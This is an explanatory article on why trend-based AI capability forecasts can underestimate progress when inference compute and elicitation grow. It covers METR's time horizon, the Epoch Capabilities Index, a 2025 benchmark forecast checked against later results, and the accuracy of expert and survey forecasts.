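# Why trend-based AI forecasts can underestimate capabilities when inference compute grows

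## What do AI capability forecasts extrapolate?

An AI capability forecast estimates what AI models will be able to do at a later date. Many of these forecasts are trend-based. The forecaster plots the scores of past models against their release dates or the amount of computation used to produce them, fits a curve, usually a straight line, and extends it into the future. The forecaster assumes that whatever raised scores in the past will keep raising them at the same rate, but doesn't need a theory of why models improve.

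That assumption can make a projection too high if progress slows, or too low if models begin to benefit from something that contributed little to the older scores, such as working much longer before each answer.

### Scores, compute and tokens

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a benchmark score is normally the share of tasks that a model gets right. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. Scores near the top or bottom of the range do little to distinguish better models from worse ones. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much the better model (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Benchmarks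 also saturate, which means that the best models all score close to the maximum, often within a few years or even months of the benchmark's release.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is fixed once training ends, however people use the model afterwards. If a model took $10^{25}$ operations to train and its successor took $10^{26}$, the successor used ten times as much training compute, or one order of magnitude more.

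Inference compute is the computation that a finished model uses each time it does a task. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The model has to run again for each token it writes, so a 10,000-token answer takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as a 100-token answer. Testers also set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens that the model may use on one task. A model with a budget of 1,000 tokens may have to stop halfway through a proof that it would have finished with 20,000.

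Reasoning models use far more of these tokens than earlier models did. Developers train them to write out long working before they answer, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to successful attempts. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. If asked how many ways eight guests can sit at a round table when two of them refuse to be neighbours, an older model might give a number straight away, while a reasoning model might try a count, check the method on a table of four, find a mistake and start again. The amount of working is often a setting. For example, the models that Ho and colleagues rank include "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64K thinking)", which has an allowance of about 64,000 tokens for its working.

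A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. With a scaffold, a model fixing a software bug can open the files, run the tests, read the error message and try again, rather than having to guess the fix from the text in its prompt.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, scaffolds, budgets and sometimes extra training to bring out what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes an example on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Before measuring a new model, METR's staff try it on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. After the main runs, they check whether the token budget was large enough.

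### The time horizon

Single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over many years, so most current trends use one of two longer scales, METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The time horizon expresses a model's capability as a task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR starts with a suite of automatically graded tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a version with 228 tasks. Training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

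METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. A very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When there is no reliable human time, METR generally uses an expert's estimate. This is common among the long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

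The model then attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the decline. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the probability that the model succeeds is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

For each model, the fitting procedure finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When $t$ equals $h$, the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the same formula for $p = 0.8$ gives the 80% time horizon, $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if $\beta$ is 1, but seven and a half minutes if $\beta$ is 0.5, because success then falls more gradually.

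The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, which has two adjustable numbers, so they are not separate measurements, and better results can raise one while lowering the other. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply.

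The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

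The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizon. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to a suite of 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The larger suite has since become too easy for the best models, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours on it as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

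### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, builds the ECI entirely from scores on 41 existing benchmarks. The ECI places all the models and benchmarks on a single scale.

The technique, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's explainer, also called *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compares it to chess ratings, which players have and chess puzzles can have as well. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

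$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score moves away from 50% as the gap between capability and difficulty grows. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that share a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 150 on the index should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

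Capability, difficulty and slope are estimated together in one fit to all the scores. The estimates share a common scale because the benchmarks have models in common. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. B's results link the two tests, so A and C can be compared even though they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks for the original version. The current index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative about capability.

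The formula determines only the differences between capabilities, so someone has to choose the scale. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the scores of all other models. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the index rises steadily over time, that is a finding about the models rather than an artifact of the method.

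A single number is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. But the predictions were good for most benchmarks with plenty of data.

### Straight lines and doubling times

Forecasters fit straight lines to the logarithm of the time horizon, but to the ECI without taking its logarithm. This is partly because time horizons span such a wide range. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take around three hours, a 5,400-fold increase according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On an ordinary axis, nearly all the older models would lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, whether from two seconds to four or from two hours to four, so exponential growth (growth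 by a constant percentage) appears as a straight line. METR compared several curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line through the raw horizons.

The two formulas supply another reason. Rewritten in terms of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), they become

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \beta\,(\ln h - \ln t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln(\text{odds}) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

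with the expected score standing in for the chance of success in the case of the ECI. The logarithm of the horizon sits where the ECI has capability, and the logarithm of the human time sits where the ECI has difficulty. So the ECI is already the kind of quantity that the horizon becomes once one takes its logarithm. The data bear this out fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line relation between their capability scores and the log horizons of the same models accounted for 85% of the variation. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI reckoned that a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

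The match depends on difficulty rising evenly with the logarithm of human time, which it does not quite do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks directly from the results of 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for the models hardly increased. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

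The slope of a line through the log horizons gives the doubling time. If the horizon goes from one hour to eight in 18 months, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is six months. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the line in the usual way to the dates at which the horizon would equal a skilled person's working day of 8 hours, week of 40 hours and year of 2,000 hours. Going from a day to a year takes almost exactly eight doublings, which is four years at a doubling time of six months, or two years and eight months at a doubling time of four months. The ECI trend is measured in points per year instead of a doubling time, because the ECI's zero point is arbitrary and a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75.

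The slope of the trend is also more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

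Each score on these charts depends on the model, on how much computation it may spend on each task, and on how people set it up and use it. METR once ran the same tasks on two evaluation platforms and got a horizon of 9.2 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4o on one and 6.0 minutes on the other. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped, but after comparing the task scores more closely, METR concluded that the scaffold and prompts accounted for some of the gap. The ECI is affected too, because the benchmark scores used to calculate it vary with the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of inference compute. The horizontal axis usually shows only release date or training compute. Giving a model ten times the token budget, or a better scaffold, can therefore raise its score without changing its position on that axis.

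## How is a trend-based projection built, and what does it leave out?

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well the best AI agents would do on three benchmarks in January 2026. It was published in February 2025, so its forecast can now be checked against the results. The paper warned that its numbers might be too low. All but one of the models in its data worked without extra inference compute, so the fitted trend included almost none of the gains later models would get from inference scaling, which means letting a model use more computation on each task.

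All three benchmarks involve working with a computer over many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported bugs and requests from real Python projects, and the agent passes if its code changes pass the project's tests. Cybench has 40 challenges from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench, made by METR, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making code run faster. The agent's starting code scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1, so a model that beats the expert's solution scores above 1.

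### One step or two

The simplest way to forecast a score is to fit it directly to the release date or to the logarithm of training compute. If $x$ is either of these, the one-step formula is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(a + b\,x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ is the curve Epoch AI uses for the ECI. With this curve, a year of progress adds more points in the middle of the range than near the top.

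A two-step method first predicts a general measure of capability, $M$, with a straight line, and then predicts the benchmark score from $M$ with a sigmoid:

$$M = a + b\,x, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(c + d\,M)$$

Pimpale and colleagues tried two versions of $M$. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The other was the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so this number accounts for about 80% of the variation in the table.

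Two possible inputs (date and training compute) and three routes to the score (directly, through Elo, or through the principal component) gave six methods to compare.

The second step adds no flexibility. Putting the first equation into the second gives $\sigma((c + da) + (db)\,x)$, which is the one-step formula with different names for its constants. The two-step method helps because it can use data from more models. Pimpale and colleagues had SWE-bench results with their own simple scaffold for only 17 models, while many more models have an Elo rating. A two-step method can fit the trend over time to the larger group and use the smaller group only to convert ratings into scores.

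### Why they chose release date and Elo

Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest to choose among the six methods. In a backtest, the forecaster fits a method to older models only, predicts the scores of newer ones, and measures the error. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights.

Predicting benchmark scores from release dates by way of Elo ratings was competitive with the other methods, and the data it needs is easier to get. Release dates and Elo ratings are usually public. Developers often keep the training compute of their best models secret. Calculating the principal component requires scores for every model on the same benchmarks with comparable prompts, which are also rare for frontier models.

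The backtest could not show how well the method predicts agents, because the leaderboard consists mostly of questions and short written exercises. The backtest also covers a period when developers improved models mainly through larger and better pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Good results on those models are evidence that the method works while pre-training remains the main source of gains, but they provide very little evidence about periods when something else is.

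### The forecasts and the results

Pimpale and colleagues made two kinds of forecast. The low-elicitation forecast was for an agent with a basic scaffold and no additional inference compute. The high-elicitation forecast extended the best publicly reported scores, which came from teams that had tuned their scaffolds, tools and prompts. One of those scores came from a scaffold that used o1. RE-Bench had no public high-elicitation results, so they made only a low-elicitation forecast for it.

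| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 76.8% | Too low by 23 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 80.9% | Too high by 6 points |
| Cybench | Low | 55% | 82% | Too low by 27 points |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 82% | Too low by 16 points |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.13 | Too low by 0.40 |

Only the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out to be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 80.9% at the end of 2025. It reviews a survey of 421 forecasters, whose median guess of 88% was also too high. The high forecast was only slightly early. Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% around March 2026, and Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. It also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex,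 released in early February, at 85%. Counting that model, despite its release a few weeks after the end of 2025, would cut the error to two points.

The low forecast for the same benchmark did much worse. In February 2026 the developers of SWE-bench published results for many models, all run with the same prompts and the same minimal scaffold, which offers only a command line (gu-log, *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, according to the top ten Simon Willison posted on his blog. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that an agent with low elicitation would score 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028. A sigmoid through those two points reaches 76.8% around January 2027, so the real result came about a year early.

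They had also expected careful elicitation to add 33 points in January 2026, but it added only about four. Part of the explanation is that the February run used a basic scaffold but ran Opus 4.5 on its "high reasoning" setting, which let it use a lot of inference compute that the low forecast had left out. We can't tell how much of the 23 points came from this compute, because Opus 4.5 also had better training than the models in the original data.

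Later results on simple scaffolds were even further from the forecast. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026 with Mini-SWE-agent, the simple scaffold that the SWE-bench developers also used in February. That is 16 months before Pimpale and colleagues expected 90% at low elicitation. Opus 5 used about 1.09 million tokens per task, so even a simple scaffold can use a great deal of inference compute.

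Some of this rise may come from models memorizing solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that tasks or their solutions have ended up in training data. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. If that is right, a score of 97% is suspiciously high, because a model that had never seen the solutions should fail most of the faulty tasks. Contamination would partly explain why scores exceeded the low forecast, but it makes the high forecast look slightly worse, because even inflated scores fell short of it.

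On Cybench, both forecasts were clearly too low. The 82% score is again from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports it in the model's system card as the average success rate on a single attempt, with a code editor, a command line and standard security tools. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 challenges, and counting the missing one as a failure would lower the score only to about 80%. The score beats both forecasts whether this setup counts as low or high elicitation.

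Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their two Cybench forecasts were only 11 points apart, and suggested that few teams had yet tried to do well on the benchmark. When a trend is fitted to scores from a benchmark few teams have worked on, it will underestimate later scores once more teams try, even if the models improve as expected. That may have happened with Cybench, alongside the growth in inference compute.

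The RE-Bench forecast was also too low, but the comparison is looser. The 1.13 is Epoch AI's figure for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the testers left out two of the seven tasks because those tasks need internet access. They gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each remaining task and kept the best attempt for all but one task. If one attempt in ten reaches a certain score, the best of 16 will reach it 81% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also did about as well as the previous Gemini models on most of the tasks and roughly doubled their scores on two, so those two raise the average a lot.

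Even so, the forecast had projected a score of 1 for December 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro passed that score 13 months earlier. An earlier sign came in May 2025, when AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same total of 32 hours, did better than the median human expert on average across five of the tasks.

### The omitted variables

Forecasters sometimes state openly that they expect past causes of progress to continue. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that their analysis largely assumes that the present course of investment, scaling and improvement will continue. Benchmark forecasts also assume that inference budgets and elicitation will either stay the same or keep growing as before, though the fit usually includes neither factor.

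A small model shows what happens when they don't. Suppose that a model's capability $C$ is

$$C = k + a\,T + b\,I + c\,E$$

where $T$ is the logarithm (to base 10) of training compute, $I$ is the logarithm of the inference compute spent on each task, and $E$ is the quality of elicitation. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ are how much each of them helps, and the score is $\sigma(C)$. Reality is messier. Better training methods matter too, and extra tokens probably help a strong model more than a weak one. But the equation is enough to show where the error comes from.

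Let $T$, $I$ and $E$ grow by $g_T$, $g_I$ and $g_E$ a year. A forecaster who plots capability against release date will find a line with the slope

$$s = a\,g_T + b\,g_I + c\,g_E$$

The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about inference compute or elicitation for this to work, because the slope already reflects the past growth of both. If all three keep growing at the same rates, the projection will be right, and this is the main attraction of using dates.

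Now suppose that growth in inference compute changes to $g_I'$ and growth in elicitation changes to $g_E'$. After $\Delta$ years, the projection will be off by

$$\text{actual} - \text{forecast} = \big[\,b\,(g_I' - g_I) + c\,(g_E' - g_E)\,\big]\,\Delta$$

If either one speeds up while the other holds steady, the forecast is too low, and the gap widens every year. A slowdown in either one makes the forecast too high.

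Fitting capability to training compute is different. Suppose the forecaster compares large and small models released at about the same time and tested in the same way. $I$ and $E$ are then the same for all of them, and the fitted slope is just $a$. Projecting forward with the expected growth in training compute gives $a\,g_T\,\Delta$, which is too low by

$$(b\,g_I + c\,g_E)\,\Delta$$

This error occurs even when nothing speeds up, because the trend line cannot include gains that come with time rather than with training compute.

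In practice a sample often covers several years, during which inference budgets and elicitation improved while training compute also grew. The fit will then wrongly credit training compute with some of those gains, and its slope can rise as high as $a + (b\,g_I + c\,g_E)/g_T$. That hides the problem for as long as the three keep growing in the same proportions. If a developer then moves money from training to inference, so that $T$ grows more slowly and $I$ does not, the projection runs too low again. (How much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute is a separate question.)

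In an invented example, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 1 to $C$, and a tenfold increase in inference compute adds 0.5. Training compute grows fourfold a year (0.6 orders of magnitude), inference compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and elicitation stays the same. A model that scores 50% today has $C = 0$. The date-based line rises by 0.7 a year, reaching $C = 1.4$ in two years, a score of 80%. The line based only on training compute reaches 1.2, or 77%.

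- If nothing changes, the date-based forecast of 80% is correct and the compute-based one is three points low.
- If inference compute starts to grow tenfold a year, the true score after two years is 90%, and both forecasts are too low.
- If inference compute stops growing, the true score is 77%. The date-based forecast is now too high, and the compute-based one happens to be right.

If inference budgets rise tenfold once and then return to their old rate of growth, capability stays 0.5 above the projected line, and a forecaster can correct the projection by moving the line up. If budgets keep growing at a faster rate, the forecaster needs a steeper line, because the gap widens and becomes large within a few years.

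Changes in elicitation can raise scores without a new model. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and reran important models, and their scores rose significantly. Repeated attempts can also raise scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% of Cybench with one attempt per challenge, and Anthropic reports 76.5% with ten, though the two figures may come from slightly different sets of challenges.

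The equation also suggests why the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified overshot. The best public scores before February 2025 came from teams who were quickly improving their scaffolds, so the fitted trend included fast growth in $E$. By early 2026 a minimal scaffold came within four points of the best score, which leaves little room for gains from clever scaffolds. Growth in $E$ seems to have slowed while growth in $I$ sped up, so that the two errors partly cancelled. This is a guess from one benchmark, and the difficulty of the remaining tasks could explain the shortfall just as well.

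Using Elo as an intermediate step means the error can enter in two places. Reasoning might raise a model's Elo rating faster than the old trend predicts, which would at least be visible in the ratings. But it might also help much more with fixing bugs than with the everyday questions people ask on Chatbot Arena. The ratings could then stay exactly on trend while the curve that converts them into benchmark scores became inaccurate. Pimpale and colleagues fitted that curve almost entirely to models that didn't use extra inference compute.

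Their uncertainty ranges don't account for a sharp rise in inference budgets either. They calculated the ranges by bootstrapping, which means drawing models at random from the data, with repeats allowed, refitting the curves and recording the new forecast, 10,000 times. This measures how much the forecast depends on which models happened to be in the sample. Every draw comes from the same older models, so none of them reflects such a rise.

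For RE-Bench, the resulting 95% range for reaching a score of 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, a span of nearly eight years. For Cybench at high elicitation, the range for reaching 90% ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, two months before that range began, and solved every challenge Anthropic gave it, according to *Cybench*, a web page that reproduces Anthropic's results. By then Anthropic was using only 35 of the 40 challenges, and the smaller set is probably easier, since Opus 4.5 scored 89% on it. If Opus 4.6 had failed all five missing challenges, it would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark, below the 90% threshold.

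## How far have recent forecasts missed, and in which direction?

Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. However, several well-informed people expected more progress in 2025 than occurred, and forecasts in one large survey were close on most of its benchmark questions. Only some of the errors have much to do with inference compute.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

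In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) abandoned a forecast she had made less than two months earlier. Cotra works at METR and had placed third among 421 people in AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

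She had started from the long-run trend. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to a little under 20 hours. Progress had looked faster recently, but she wasn't sure the faster pace was real, so she raised her forecast only to 24 hours, which amounts to one doubling about every six months.

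Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few long tasks and the model could do most of them. Of the 19 tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also completed projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler and porting a large game, though such projects have unusually exact specifications. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

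How far off the January median of 24 hours was depends on how fast horizons kept growing. If they doubled every 135 days, a 12-hour horizon in February would reach about 65 hours by the end of the year. Even a horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, would reach about 29. The January median therefore looks too low on almost any reading of the result. The new guess of 100 hours may be too high, however, because reaching it from 12 hours by December requires a doubling every 108 days. The suite Cotra was using could not settle the matter because it can't reliably measure such long horizons.

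The 135-day figure comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who had earlier overestimated AI progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled seeing fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which he thought might produce an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon less than a third as long. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress had sped up less than he had thought possible, and he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years.

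That revision now looks too cautious. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes on METR's larger task suite. At Greenblatt's rate, the longest horizon would have grown to 7.5 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out six months later. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling every 104 days. But the interval around that estimate easily includes 7.5 hours, so this is weak evidence against Greenblatt's forecast.

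The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a much larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, more than seven months before the forecast deadline.

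### Benchmark forecasts for 2025

AI Digest's survey shows that people can sometimes forecast benchmarks well. Respondents made their predictions around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI compared them with the results. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
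|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

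The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. The OSWorld miss looked smaller at first because Epoch AI had recorded the outcome as 66.3%, and the share of intervals may be based on that older figure.

Most of the intervals were about the right width, except those for revenue. The 70% on Cybench is weak evidence because everyone was predicting the same number, so a single surprise puts many people's intervals wrong at once. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology, so they didn't underestimate every change related to AI.

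These forecasters were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But that belief doesn't seem to explain their accuracy. Respondents who expected such machines to arrive later forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2026

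The LEAP panel did much worse with LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast about five years early, scoring 33% soon after the survey closed (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

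That score is based on little evidence, though. The test had only 15 hard problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so scores are bound to jump around.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored forecasts by experts, superforecasters, the public and himself. He concluded that all of them had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most of all, and that his own forecasts had been better than most.

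| Measure | Panel's forecast for end of 2026 | Todd's forecast | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours (range about 5 to 9) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts 14% | 23% | 33% or 53% by end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI company revenue (annualised) | Superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $225 billion for the leading companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

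For LiveCodeBench Pro, the institute gives 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, while Todd gives 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. The problems change over time, which may explain the gap. The experts' forecast was far too low by either figure.

FrontierMath was a much clearer miss. Todd forecast 97% for 2030, and the best model had reached 94% by September 2026. The panel's time-horizon forecasts are harder to fault. Todd considers the typical forecast of about three hours to have been beaten in the spring, but the median forecasts from experts and superforecasters were slightly above METR's May result.

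Todd published his scorecard in October 2026, more than two months before most of the forecasts came due. Because the best score on a benchmark never goes down, a forecast could already have proved too low by then, but not too high. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast, for example, may turn out to be too high. The large misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro will stand, but the full set of forecasts may look more balanced at the end of the year.

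AI's progress at forecasting has also surprised forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI models with superforecasters on questions about future events. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that the median superforecaster in a LEAP survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute thought the models had probably drawn level (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, and the institute had to estimate how they would do now because it last collected their predictions in 2024. But the professional forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he had come to think AI forecasters were close to human performance, which he hadn't believed a year earlier.

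### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Because the scenario attaches dates to many of its numbers, its authors could later calculate the pace of real events relative to it. A pace of 1 means events are happening as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long.

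The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace at the end of 2025. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

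The grade for AI 2027's time horizon forecast depends on which curve is used. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that the graph was supposed to show. Anyone who cites the time horizon as proof that AI 2027 was too fast, or right on schedule, therefore needs to specify the curve.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise could come from a change in what they counted, because they dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Revenue had meanwhile moved further ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that AI 2027 has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

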